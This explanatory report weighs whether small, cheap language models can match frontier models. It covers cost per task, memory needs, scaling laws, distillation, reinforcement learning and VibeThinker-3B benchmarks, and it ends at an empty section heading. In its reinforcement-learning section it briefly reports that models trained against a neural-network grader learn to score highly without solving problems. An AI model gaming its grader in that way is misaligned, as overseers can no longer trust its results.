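# Can small, cheap language models match frontier models on analytical tasks? Accuracy, cost and access

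## What counts as small, cheap and frontier, and how cost is counted

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to write text, including proofs, diagnoses and computer code. Companies sell access to them at very different prices. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, tested two models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, on the same tasks. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task and Muse Ember $0.14, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Muse Ember scored 36.

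How much those eight points matter depends on the work. If a cheap model's analysis is equally good, a rural clinic can get answers as sound as an investment bank's for a fiftieth of the price, and access to good analysis depends much less on money. But the bank keeps its advantage if the cheap model fails specifically on the hard cases, and the clinic may never notice that its answers are worse.

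In 2026, "small", "cheap" and "open" mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably, which can make the question unclear.

### Parameters, tokens and reasoning effort

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to turn input into output. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model family splits text differently, so the same page can contain more tokens for one model than for another. Companies generally charge by their own model's tokens, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes, so price lists are slightly less comparable than they look.

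A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 276 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active ones, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The active count determines how much computation each token takes, but the model needs enough memory for all its parameters because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

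Most current models can also write out their working before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how many tokens they use to do so. Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, can be set to low, medium or xhigh effort. Lowering the effort does not reliably save money. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the model, warns that hasty analysis in tasks with many steps can lead to failures and retries that use more tokens overall.

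A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were frontier models in mid-2026, and both companies have released stronger ones since. A useful measure of a small or open-weight model is therefore its lag, which is how long after a frontier model it reaches the same score. Developers can shorten the lag by distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

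### How much memory a model needs

To run at a usable speed, a model needs all its parameters in fast memory. The calculation is short:

memory for parameters (in bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8 27B take up 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits each, a common precision for published models, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits each. The precision therefore affects which hardware can run the model. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, matches the 16-bit version to a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version to a 24 GB card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card.

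Quantization rounds a model's parameters to fewer bits, which loses some fidelity. Atomic Chat, which publishes compressed versions of Qwen3.8 27B, reports that its 13.8 GB version has the same top choice for the next token as the original model 92.4% of the time. For its most compressed version, which is under 10 GB, agreement drops to 76.3%, and the company advises against using it. The practical limit of compression for this model is therefore not far below the 4-bit size.

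Besides its parameters, a running model needs memory for supporting software and for a cache of intermediate results from the text it has read so far. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a hardware guide, estimates about 17 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens: 12.6 for the parameters (the same 13.5 GB, counted in binary gigabytes), 2 for the cache and 2.5 for supporting software. The cache figure looks about four times too high. It would be right only if all 64 of the model's layers kept a cache that grows with the text, but Qwen's model card lists 16 layers of that kind. With 16, the cache needs roughly half a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens at 16-bit precision. For the full 262,144 tokens that the model can natively read at once, it needs about 17 GB, which is more than the 4-bit parameters take up. A person checking a short proof can therefore use a smaller machine than a person comparing several hundred pages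 of contracts.

In practice, "4-bit" files are somewhat larger than 13.5 GB, partly because their makers leave the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8* download is 16.1 GB, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B* guide advises planning for 17 to 19 GB of memory. One good consumer graphics card or a well-equipped laptop can provide that. A 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take 20 GB, close to the limit of a 24 GB card, so "small model" can reasonably mean one with up to about 40 billion parameters.

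### Small is not cheap, and open is not small

Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026, is a small model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents it as small enough for a laptop, and Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* page offers it as a 20 GB file for Macs with at least 32 GB of memory. It has 26 billion parameters, of which 5.4 billion are active. Half the model's layers run three times for every token, and the active count includes these repeats, so only 3.1 billion distinct parameters are used on a text token. Using few parameters per token saves computation but hardly any memory. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* guide lists a memory requirement of 17 to 18 GB at 4 bits, about as much as Qwen3.8 27B needs with five times as many active parameters.

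A small model can be expensive to rent. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) puts the cost of Inkling 2 Mini at $0.59 per task and that of Qwen3.8 27B at $3.53. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, scored higher than both and cost $0.15 per task. These figures assume a hosted service that charges by the token. Somebody who runs Qwen3.8 27B at home pays for the machine and electricity instead, and may have a long wait, since each task took 38 minutes in Artificial Analysis' tests.

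Muse Ember is currently a prominent cheap model, but nobody outside Meta can say with confidence whether it is small. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gives prices and test results but no parameter count, and "smallest" compares Muse Ember only with Meta's other models. Developers of closed models often don't disclose their size. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new releases, lists OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Luna as "size unknown", and the news article *Meta Sparks A Price War* similarly treats the size of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as unknown. A good result from a cheap closed model is therefore evidence of what a given sum buys, but not of how few parameters would have been enough.

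An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is open-weight and has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1,400 GB and would need nearly sixty 24 GB cards, whereas a small model fits on one. A developer ran an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens per second. At that speed, 12,000 tokens of working take about 13 minutes.

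Nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3 will therefore rent it from a company with a data centre. Open weights still help these customers, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price. The licence limits this competition, however. Lambert points out that firms selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. News that open models have nearly caught up may well be about models of this size, in which case it has little bearing on what a laptop can do.

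### What an analytical task is

An analytical task requires a person or model to work out an answer in steps, from given or recalled information. Naming the capital of Peru or fixing the spelling in a letter doesn't count. The evidence on small and cheap models covers mathematics, science questions, clinical reasoning, coding, and the analysis of documents and data.

Testers grade analytical tasks in more varied ways than a reader could tell from the headline scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes several. In CritPt, a science test, models must return a number, a formula or a short program, which a grading server marks right or wrong. In FrontierCode 2.0, models change the code of existing software projects, and failing one blocking check brings the task's score to zero. GDP.pdf asks questions about long documents in ten fields and credits only answers that satisfy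 every point of a marking scheme. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, gives relative scores by comparing models' work in pairs, on how well each did the task against a marking scheme and on the quality of its analysis and presentation.

The company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine such tests. It is a convenient measure, but not purely of analysis, since 15% of it comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of recall and willingness to admit ignorance. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 and 20 in November because the company had changed the tests.

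### Cost per task and cost per correct answer

Companies that sell access to models usually quote three prices, each per million tokens. Input is the text a user sends. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier request and can reuse, at a steep discount. Output is everything the model writes, including its working. The cost of one attempt at a task is then:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

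Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache, and Artificial Analysis includes that charge. Cost depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token, so a model with a low token price can still be expensive if its output is long.

On 9 November 2026 Muse Ember cost $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.004 per million cached tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), which is investor research, assumes that a typical multi-step task uses 12,000 output tokens. Artificial Analysis uses a ratio of seven cached tokens to two input tokens to one output token. At that ratio, an illustrative task with 12,000 output tokens would also use 24,000 input tokens and 84,000 cached tokens. The input would cost $0.0024, the cached input $0.0003 and the output $0.0060, for a total of $0.0087 per attempt. Without the cache discount,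 the total would be $0.017.

Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.14, about sixteen times higher, because its tasks are much longer. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps, rereads its history at each step. If it rereads 100,000 tokens two hundred times, the cached input alone costs $0.08, even at Muse Ember's price.

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one, so a fairer measure divides by the success rate:

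cost per correct answer = cost per task ÷ share of tasks answered correctly

If Muse Ember got 60% of the illustrative tasks right, each correct answer would cost about 1.5 cents. DoiT, a cloud-services company, reads the same formula as the expected cost of retrying until a task is solved. That reading also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and that every attempt has the same chance of success. PitchBook objects that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, which seems right. Suppose a model always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. Its cost per correct answer is still 1.5 cents, but the other four need a better model or a person, however many times the user retries. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking answers and the harm from undetected errors. In clinical work, either could easily outweigh a bill of a few cents.

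List prices come with conditions too. Muse Ember's rates triple for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, which affects anyone analysing very long documents, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Meta charges $4.25 per million output tokens for another model, Muse Spark 1.3, but only $0.20 if the customer lets Meta use their data to improve its products, according to Meta's *Muse Spark* page. A hospital or law firm with confidential files can hardly agree to that condition.

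### The cost-accuracy frontier

A model can be dropped from consideration if another model is both cheaper and at least as accurate. The remaining models form the cost-accuracy frontier. A weak model can be on this frontier if it is cheap enough, so "frontier" has a different meaning here than in "frontier model".

Meta published figures for Muse Ember and two competing models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at several levels of reasoning effort. The figures use Intelligence Index scores, which this report treats as a proxy for accuracy.

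| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, high | $0.073 | 21.4 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | $0.092 | 24.6 | yes |
| GPT-6 Luna, xhigh | $0.104 | 23.3 | no |
| Muse Ember, xhigh | $0.116 | 33.9 | yes |
| Muse Ember, max | $0.136 | 35.8 | yes |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | $0.152 | 27.8 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | $0.159 | 29.6 | no |
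| Claude Haiku 5.5, xhigh | $0.248 | 34.3 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | $0.411 | 36.2 | yes |

The rows run from cheapest to most expensive, and a model is on the frontier if it scores higher than every row above it. All three models are on the frontier at some effort setting, so whether Claude Haiku 5.5 is on it depends on the setting. In the last row, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores only 0.4 points higher than Muse Ember, at three times the price. If the scores were rounded to whole numbers, the two would tie and Claude Haiku 5.5 would drop off the frontier in that row.

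Meta also writes that Muse Ember delivers "more intelligence per dollar" than either rival at any setting. Dividing score by cost in Meta's table gives about 292 points per dollar for Muse Ember at xhigh and 293 for GPT-6 Luna at high, which is a tie. The ratio is a poor guide in any case, because a model can get a high ratio by doing easy tasks very cheaply. A model that scores at most 21 is no use for a task that needs a score of 33, even if it costs much less.

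## Theoretical limits on what a small model can store and do

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB, and one with 1 trillion takes up 500 GB. Researchers have estimated how much less the smaller model can store and do, using information theory and curves fitted to hundreds of training runs.

### Trading size for training data

During training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses, the Chinchilla scaling law:

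L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. More data can shrink the third term almost to zero, but it doesn't change the second.

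*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its own fit, to 240 data points recovered from a published chart, gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a 3-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.299 after 60 billion training tokens, 2.163 after 600 billion, 2.105 after 6 trillion and 2.080 after 60 trillion. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. No amount of data would take this model's loss below 2.061, which a model with about 20 billion parameters would reach after only 400 billion tokens. A trillion-parameter model would reach 1.878 after 20 trillion tokens.

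Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed training budget, the corrected formula gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who expect heavy use have good reason to train on far more tokens per parameter. After 6 trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model matches a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 250 billion. Training the smaller model takes between five and six times as much computation, but generating each token afterwards takes about a quarter as much. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which is about 889 per parameter.

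The formula probably overestimates how well small models perform at these extremes. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), very small models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but the standard fit overestimated how much the extra data helped. The figure for the trillion-parameter model is also uncertain, since it extrapolates far beyond the models in the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows.

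### How many facts fit in a parameter

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show which abilities a small model lacks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured one ability, storing facts, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The researchers picked nearly all of these at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. For example, a university picked from 300 options provides 8.2 bits, and the five random attributes together provide about 47 bits per person.

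Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on up to 20 million such people. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided by its number of parameters. The answer was about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of model, provided that each fact came up about 1,000 times in training. At that rate:

3 billion parameters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 GB

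1 trillion parameters × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits = 250 GB

Even the smaller figure would be enough to describe more than 100 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. By this count, a model the size of Qwen3.8 27B has room for the standard textbooks of every profession, and should run short of space mainly for rarer material, such as case reports or local regulations.

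The number of bits stored per parameter is less certain than the ratio between models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. That raises the two totals to 1.35 GB and 450 GB, but the large model still holds 333 times as much.

Real models probably store far less than the maximum. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for these rarer facts fell by a factor of 20, or by a factor of 2 if the useful text was labelled with its source. Compressing the models by rounding their parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop would hold 2.4 GB of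 facts instead of 6.75 GB. That estimate is probably too low, because the experiments tested only one rounding method, on models filled to capacity.

A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much. Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion parameters, should therefore be able to store about as much as a dense model with 20 billion.

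### Why reasoning should compress better than facts

The city where each invented person worked took almost no space to store, because it was always the city where their employer had its headquarters. A model could learn the locations of 263 headquarters and use them to work out the city for millions of people. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) generalizes this to any case where one base fact determines many answers, since a model then needs to store only the base fact. Reasoning reduces the number of separate facts a model has to store, but the memory limit remains.

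Some facts can't be worked out from other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. Someone who knows only that it lies between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits of information to identify it, and can't get them by reasoning. Sums, by contrast, can be calculated. *T1* (2025) shows that a table of correct and incorrect sums grows with the cube of the largest number in it, but a model that can call a calculator doesn't need to memorise any of the table.

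Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, turned this contrast into a hypothesis about model size. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers needs relatively few parameters because it consists of reusable operations, such as searching, satisfying constraints and correcting errors, while broad knowledge needs many because it covers many unrelated facts. They proposed this to explain why their own 3-billion-parameter model did so well in mathematics and programming but less well on knowledge-heavy science questions, so its scores can't also serve as an independent test of the hypothesis.

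*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) offers better evidence that reasoning takes fewer parameters to store than facts. For a given training budget, the best model size was larger for knowledge questions than for code, even after correcting for how much of the training data was relevant to each. More code in the training data also raised the best size for code, so reasoning still takes up some of a model's capacity.

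How much this helps depends on how many facts an analysis needs. A proof in elementary number theory needs few, but a diagnosis may require knowing about a disease that the model has never properly learned. If the model leaves that disease off its list of possibilities, even excellent reasoning about the others will give a wrong answer.

Retrieval can supply facts that a small model has not stored. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them five retrieved passages with each question. In the median case, a collection with one token of text per model parameter provided 91% of the largest gain they observed. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that collection would be about 12 GB of plain text, which fits on a laptop. Most of the benefit remained when the collection contained only text from the model's own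 training, so the training text evidently contained much that the models could not recall without retrieval.

Retrieval didn't make up for a model's small size, though. It raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but on multiple-choice tests it raised accuracy more in larger ones, which were better at telling the correct answer from the alternatives. The models tested were much weaker than current small models, which may use retrieved text better. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) adds that the benefit of retrieval depends on the index, the query and the model's ability to use the retrieved text. A model that has never learned of a rare disease may not search for it.

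### Errors over many steps

If each step of an analysis succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the result, the probability of completing n steps is p^n. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate that the success rate falls to a given level s after ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
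|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

A model with 99.9% accuracy on single steps scores only slightly higher than one with 99%, but it can handle tasks ten times as long.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the idea to software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, it has a half-life like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. This model fitted METR's data reasonably well. Under it, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute.

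Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to establish this. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 90% on the other half would have an average success rate of 67% over 10 steps, 48% over 50 and 45% over 100. It would seem to grow more reliable during a task, but only because it fails nearly all the hard tasks early on. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, the models did worse on the same first steps when they had to do twice as many steps in total.

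One error can also make later errors more likely, in which case the simple formula would be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' earlier answers and found that later answers got worse, even in very large models. Letting Qwen3 models reason before each answer removed the effect.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that it is too pessimistic to assume accuracy decays exponentially. According to the paper, if errors accumulated evenly, repeated attempts would fail repeatedly, but in practice a majority vote over several attempts often improves accuracy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, so the right one can win a vote even if most attempts fail.

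Models can also correct their errors, which is a stronger reason to doubt the formula. If a model gets 95% of steps right and fixes four-fifths of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. Larger models are not clearly better at fixing their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, an old model with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a model with 94% accuracy fixed only 16.7%, possibly because the few errors a strong model makes are the hard ones. A small model should therefore benefit most where an external check, such as a test suite for code, catches its mistakes.

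### The densing law

Small models can still improve within these limits, because developers keep finding better data and training methods. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast they improve. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores. Dividing that number by the given model's actual parameter count gives its capability density. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

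Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For instance, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with about a third of the parameters. If the trend held at every size, a 27-billion-parameter model would match a trillion-parameter one after 5.2 doublings, or about 17 months.

The rise in density is a trend in past scores, and no theory guarantees that it will continue. It follows the best model at each date rather than a typical one, and Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on which tests and reference models are used. Their largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so density figures for big models are extrapolated. Leaked test questions could also raise a model's measured density without making it more capable.

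The five tests use short problems, so the law does not cover long tasks or the recall of rare facts. The capacity limit implies that recall should stop improving once a model's storage is full, and Li found no clear improvement in recall over time among open models of equal size.

### What tests should find

If these arguments are right, small models should come close to frontier models, with a lag of perhaps a year or two, on short problems that need few facts and have checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. On questions about rare facts, the gap should be wide, depend on total rather than active parameters, and persist across model generations unless the model can search. On long tasks, a small difference in accuracy per step should grow into a large difference in completed work, except where tests or tools catch errors.

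If small models trailed frontier models by as much on short proofs as on obscure dates, that would be evidence against the idea that reasoning compresses better than facts. If they did as well as frontier models on long tasks without outside checks, compounding errors would matter much less than the simple formula implies.

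## Experiments on training small models and letting them think longer

Researchers have tried two ways to make small models match much larger ones on problems with checkable answers. One is post-training, which means training a model further after it has learned to predict text. The other is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and let it write more, or make more attempts, before it gives a final answer.

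### Distillation

Distillation, where the owner of the larger model allows it, usually goes like this:

1. Developers collect problems, preferably with known answers or with tests that can check a program.
2. A strong model, the teacher, writes one or more full solutions to each problem.
3. A filter throws out solutions with a wrong final answer, and programs that fail their tests.
4. The small model, the student, trains on the rest by learning to predict each solution token by token.

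The student model learns to write whole solutions like the teacher's. Its accuracy on new problems depends heavily on which problems it is trained on and how the solutions are filtered, and early attempts were weak on both. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They removed duplicates and non-English text from the largest batch, but this does not remove wrong answers.

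The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. On standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Yet when crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they rated about 70% of an imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. One imitation answer about a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, down to the closing summary, but was completely wrong.

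Narrow imitation worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled one test of facts from Wikipedia, and accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Training on a much larger and broader set of conversations had not improved accuracy on the same test. These models are long obsolete, but the result is still a good reason to distrust anyone who judges a cheap model by reading its answers, especially outside their own field.

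### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems itself and training reinforces whatever worked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a model of 671 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program then rewarded attempts that ended in the right answer, with a further reward for following the required format. The procedure compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

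advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone having to write a worked solution or grade the steps.

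Over 10,400 training steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because in long training runs models learn to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

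This method is harder to use on a weak model. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases, compared with 3% for a model that solves it 20% of the time. Distillation avoids this problem by supplying correct solutions that the small model would rarely find itself.

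That probably explains what DeepSeek found when it tried both. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) says the company trained existing open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, its finished reasoning model, and reported that these models did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the R1 samples outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

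However, the students did not generally match their teacher. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists R1 at 79.8 on AIME 2024, its 70-billion-parameter student at 70.0 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student at 28.5. A model as small as the last one can score much higher, since the same paper introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, a model of equal size from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, which scored 80.3. Its developers used distillation first and then reinforcement learning, so the model could already solve a fair share of the problems when the second stage began.

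### Whether very small students can learn from long solutions

R1's long solutions, full of second thoughts and checks, may not be good teaching material for a tiny model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Some solutions were long and reflective, and others were short and direct. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests for the students from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

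| Student's parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long solutions. Learning from a stronger teacher could also lower a student's score. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 16.9 after learning from one with 72 billion. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short, higher than with either kind alone.

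Some of these differences depend heavily on a few problems. The AIME set has 30 problems, and two of them account for over two-fifths of the gap between long and short solutions at 3 billion parameters. The pattern across model sizes and families is more convincing than any single row.

Later results suggest that the problem was mostly too little data and preparation. DeepSeek gave its students more than a hundred times as many samples. VibeThinker-3B, which is the same size as one of the students that did poorly, did very well after a training stage that used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. The comparison is loose, because its developers were not testing the earlier finding, used a different base model and added reinforcement learning. It still shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn from long solutions. Li and colleagues had found a hint of this, since a 1.5-billion-parameter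 model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size.

### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B, released in June 2026, is probably the strongest evidence so far that a very small model can reason at a high level. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model for programming. They took problems with reliable answers or tests and rewrote them into many new ones. Strong teacher models solved each new problem several times, and the most common answer served as the label. The researchers kept several different correct solutions to each problem so that the small model would learn more than one way to solve it.

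The student model trained on the whole collection five times, then twice on a harder selection of problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed at least six times out of eight. The researchers saved copies of the model at intervals during this training. For each subject, they picked the copy that found the most valid solutions over several attempts. They then merged the chosen copies into one model.

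Reinforcement learning followed, first in mathematics, then programming, then science. The method resembles DeepSeek's, but gives most weight to problems that the model currently solves about half the time, because those provide both successes and failures to learn from. Late in the mathematics stage, short correct solutions received slightly higher rewards than long ones, to reduce wasted tokens. The researchers then collected correct solutions from all three stages and trained a single model on them. A final round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions about format and content.

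Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes that the model's developers give no total for computing time, and that without experiments removing one stage at a time, nobody can tell how much each stage contributed. The best available guide to the cost is VibeThinker-1.5B, whose post-training took about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 data-centre cards, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* puts the equivalent figure for DeepSeek-R1 at $294,000. Neither figure includes training the base model, which is usually the expensive part. VibeThinker-3B almost certainly cost more than VibeThinker-1.5B, since it is twice as large and went through more stages with longer solutions.

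The table compares VibeThinker-3B with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from late 2025 whose size is unknown.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
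| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (competitive programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.5 | 60.7 | 70.4 |

VibeThinker-3B performs about as well in mathematics as a model that has 224 times as many parameters and came out roughly six months earlier. At the densing law's doubling time of 3.3 months, shrinking a model that much would take about 26 months. On these tests, specialised training evidently achieved this reduction much faster than general progress would have.

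The tie on AIME 2026 is weak evidence that the small model matches larger ones, because the exam hardly separates strong models any more. All nine leading models for which Xu and colleagues list a score got between 89.8 and 95.8. Larger models do better on harder problems. On OJBench, DeepSeek V3.2 beats the small model by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro beats it by 20. If reasoning compresses well, these gaps should be much smaller, because the problems need few facts and tests can check the answers. Either reasoning compresses less well than proponents think, or the training fell short of what 3 billion parameters allow.

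The comparison is also inexact because, as Raschka points out, the other models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards rather than from one shared test. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little.

#### Where it falls short

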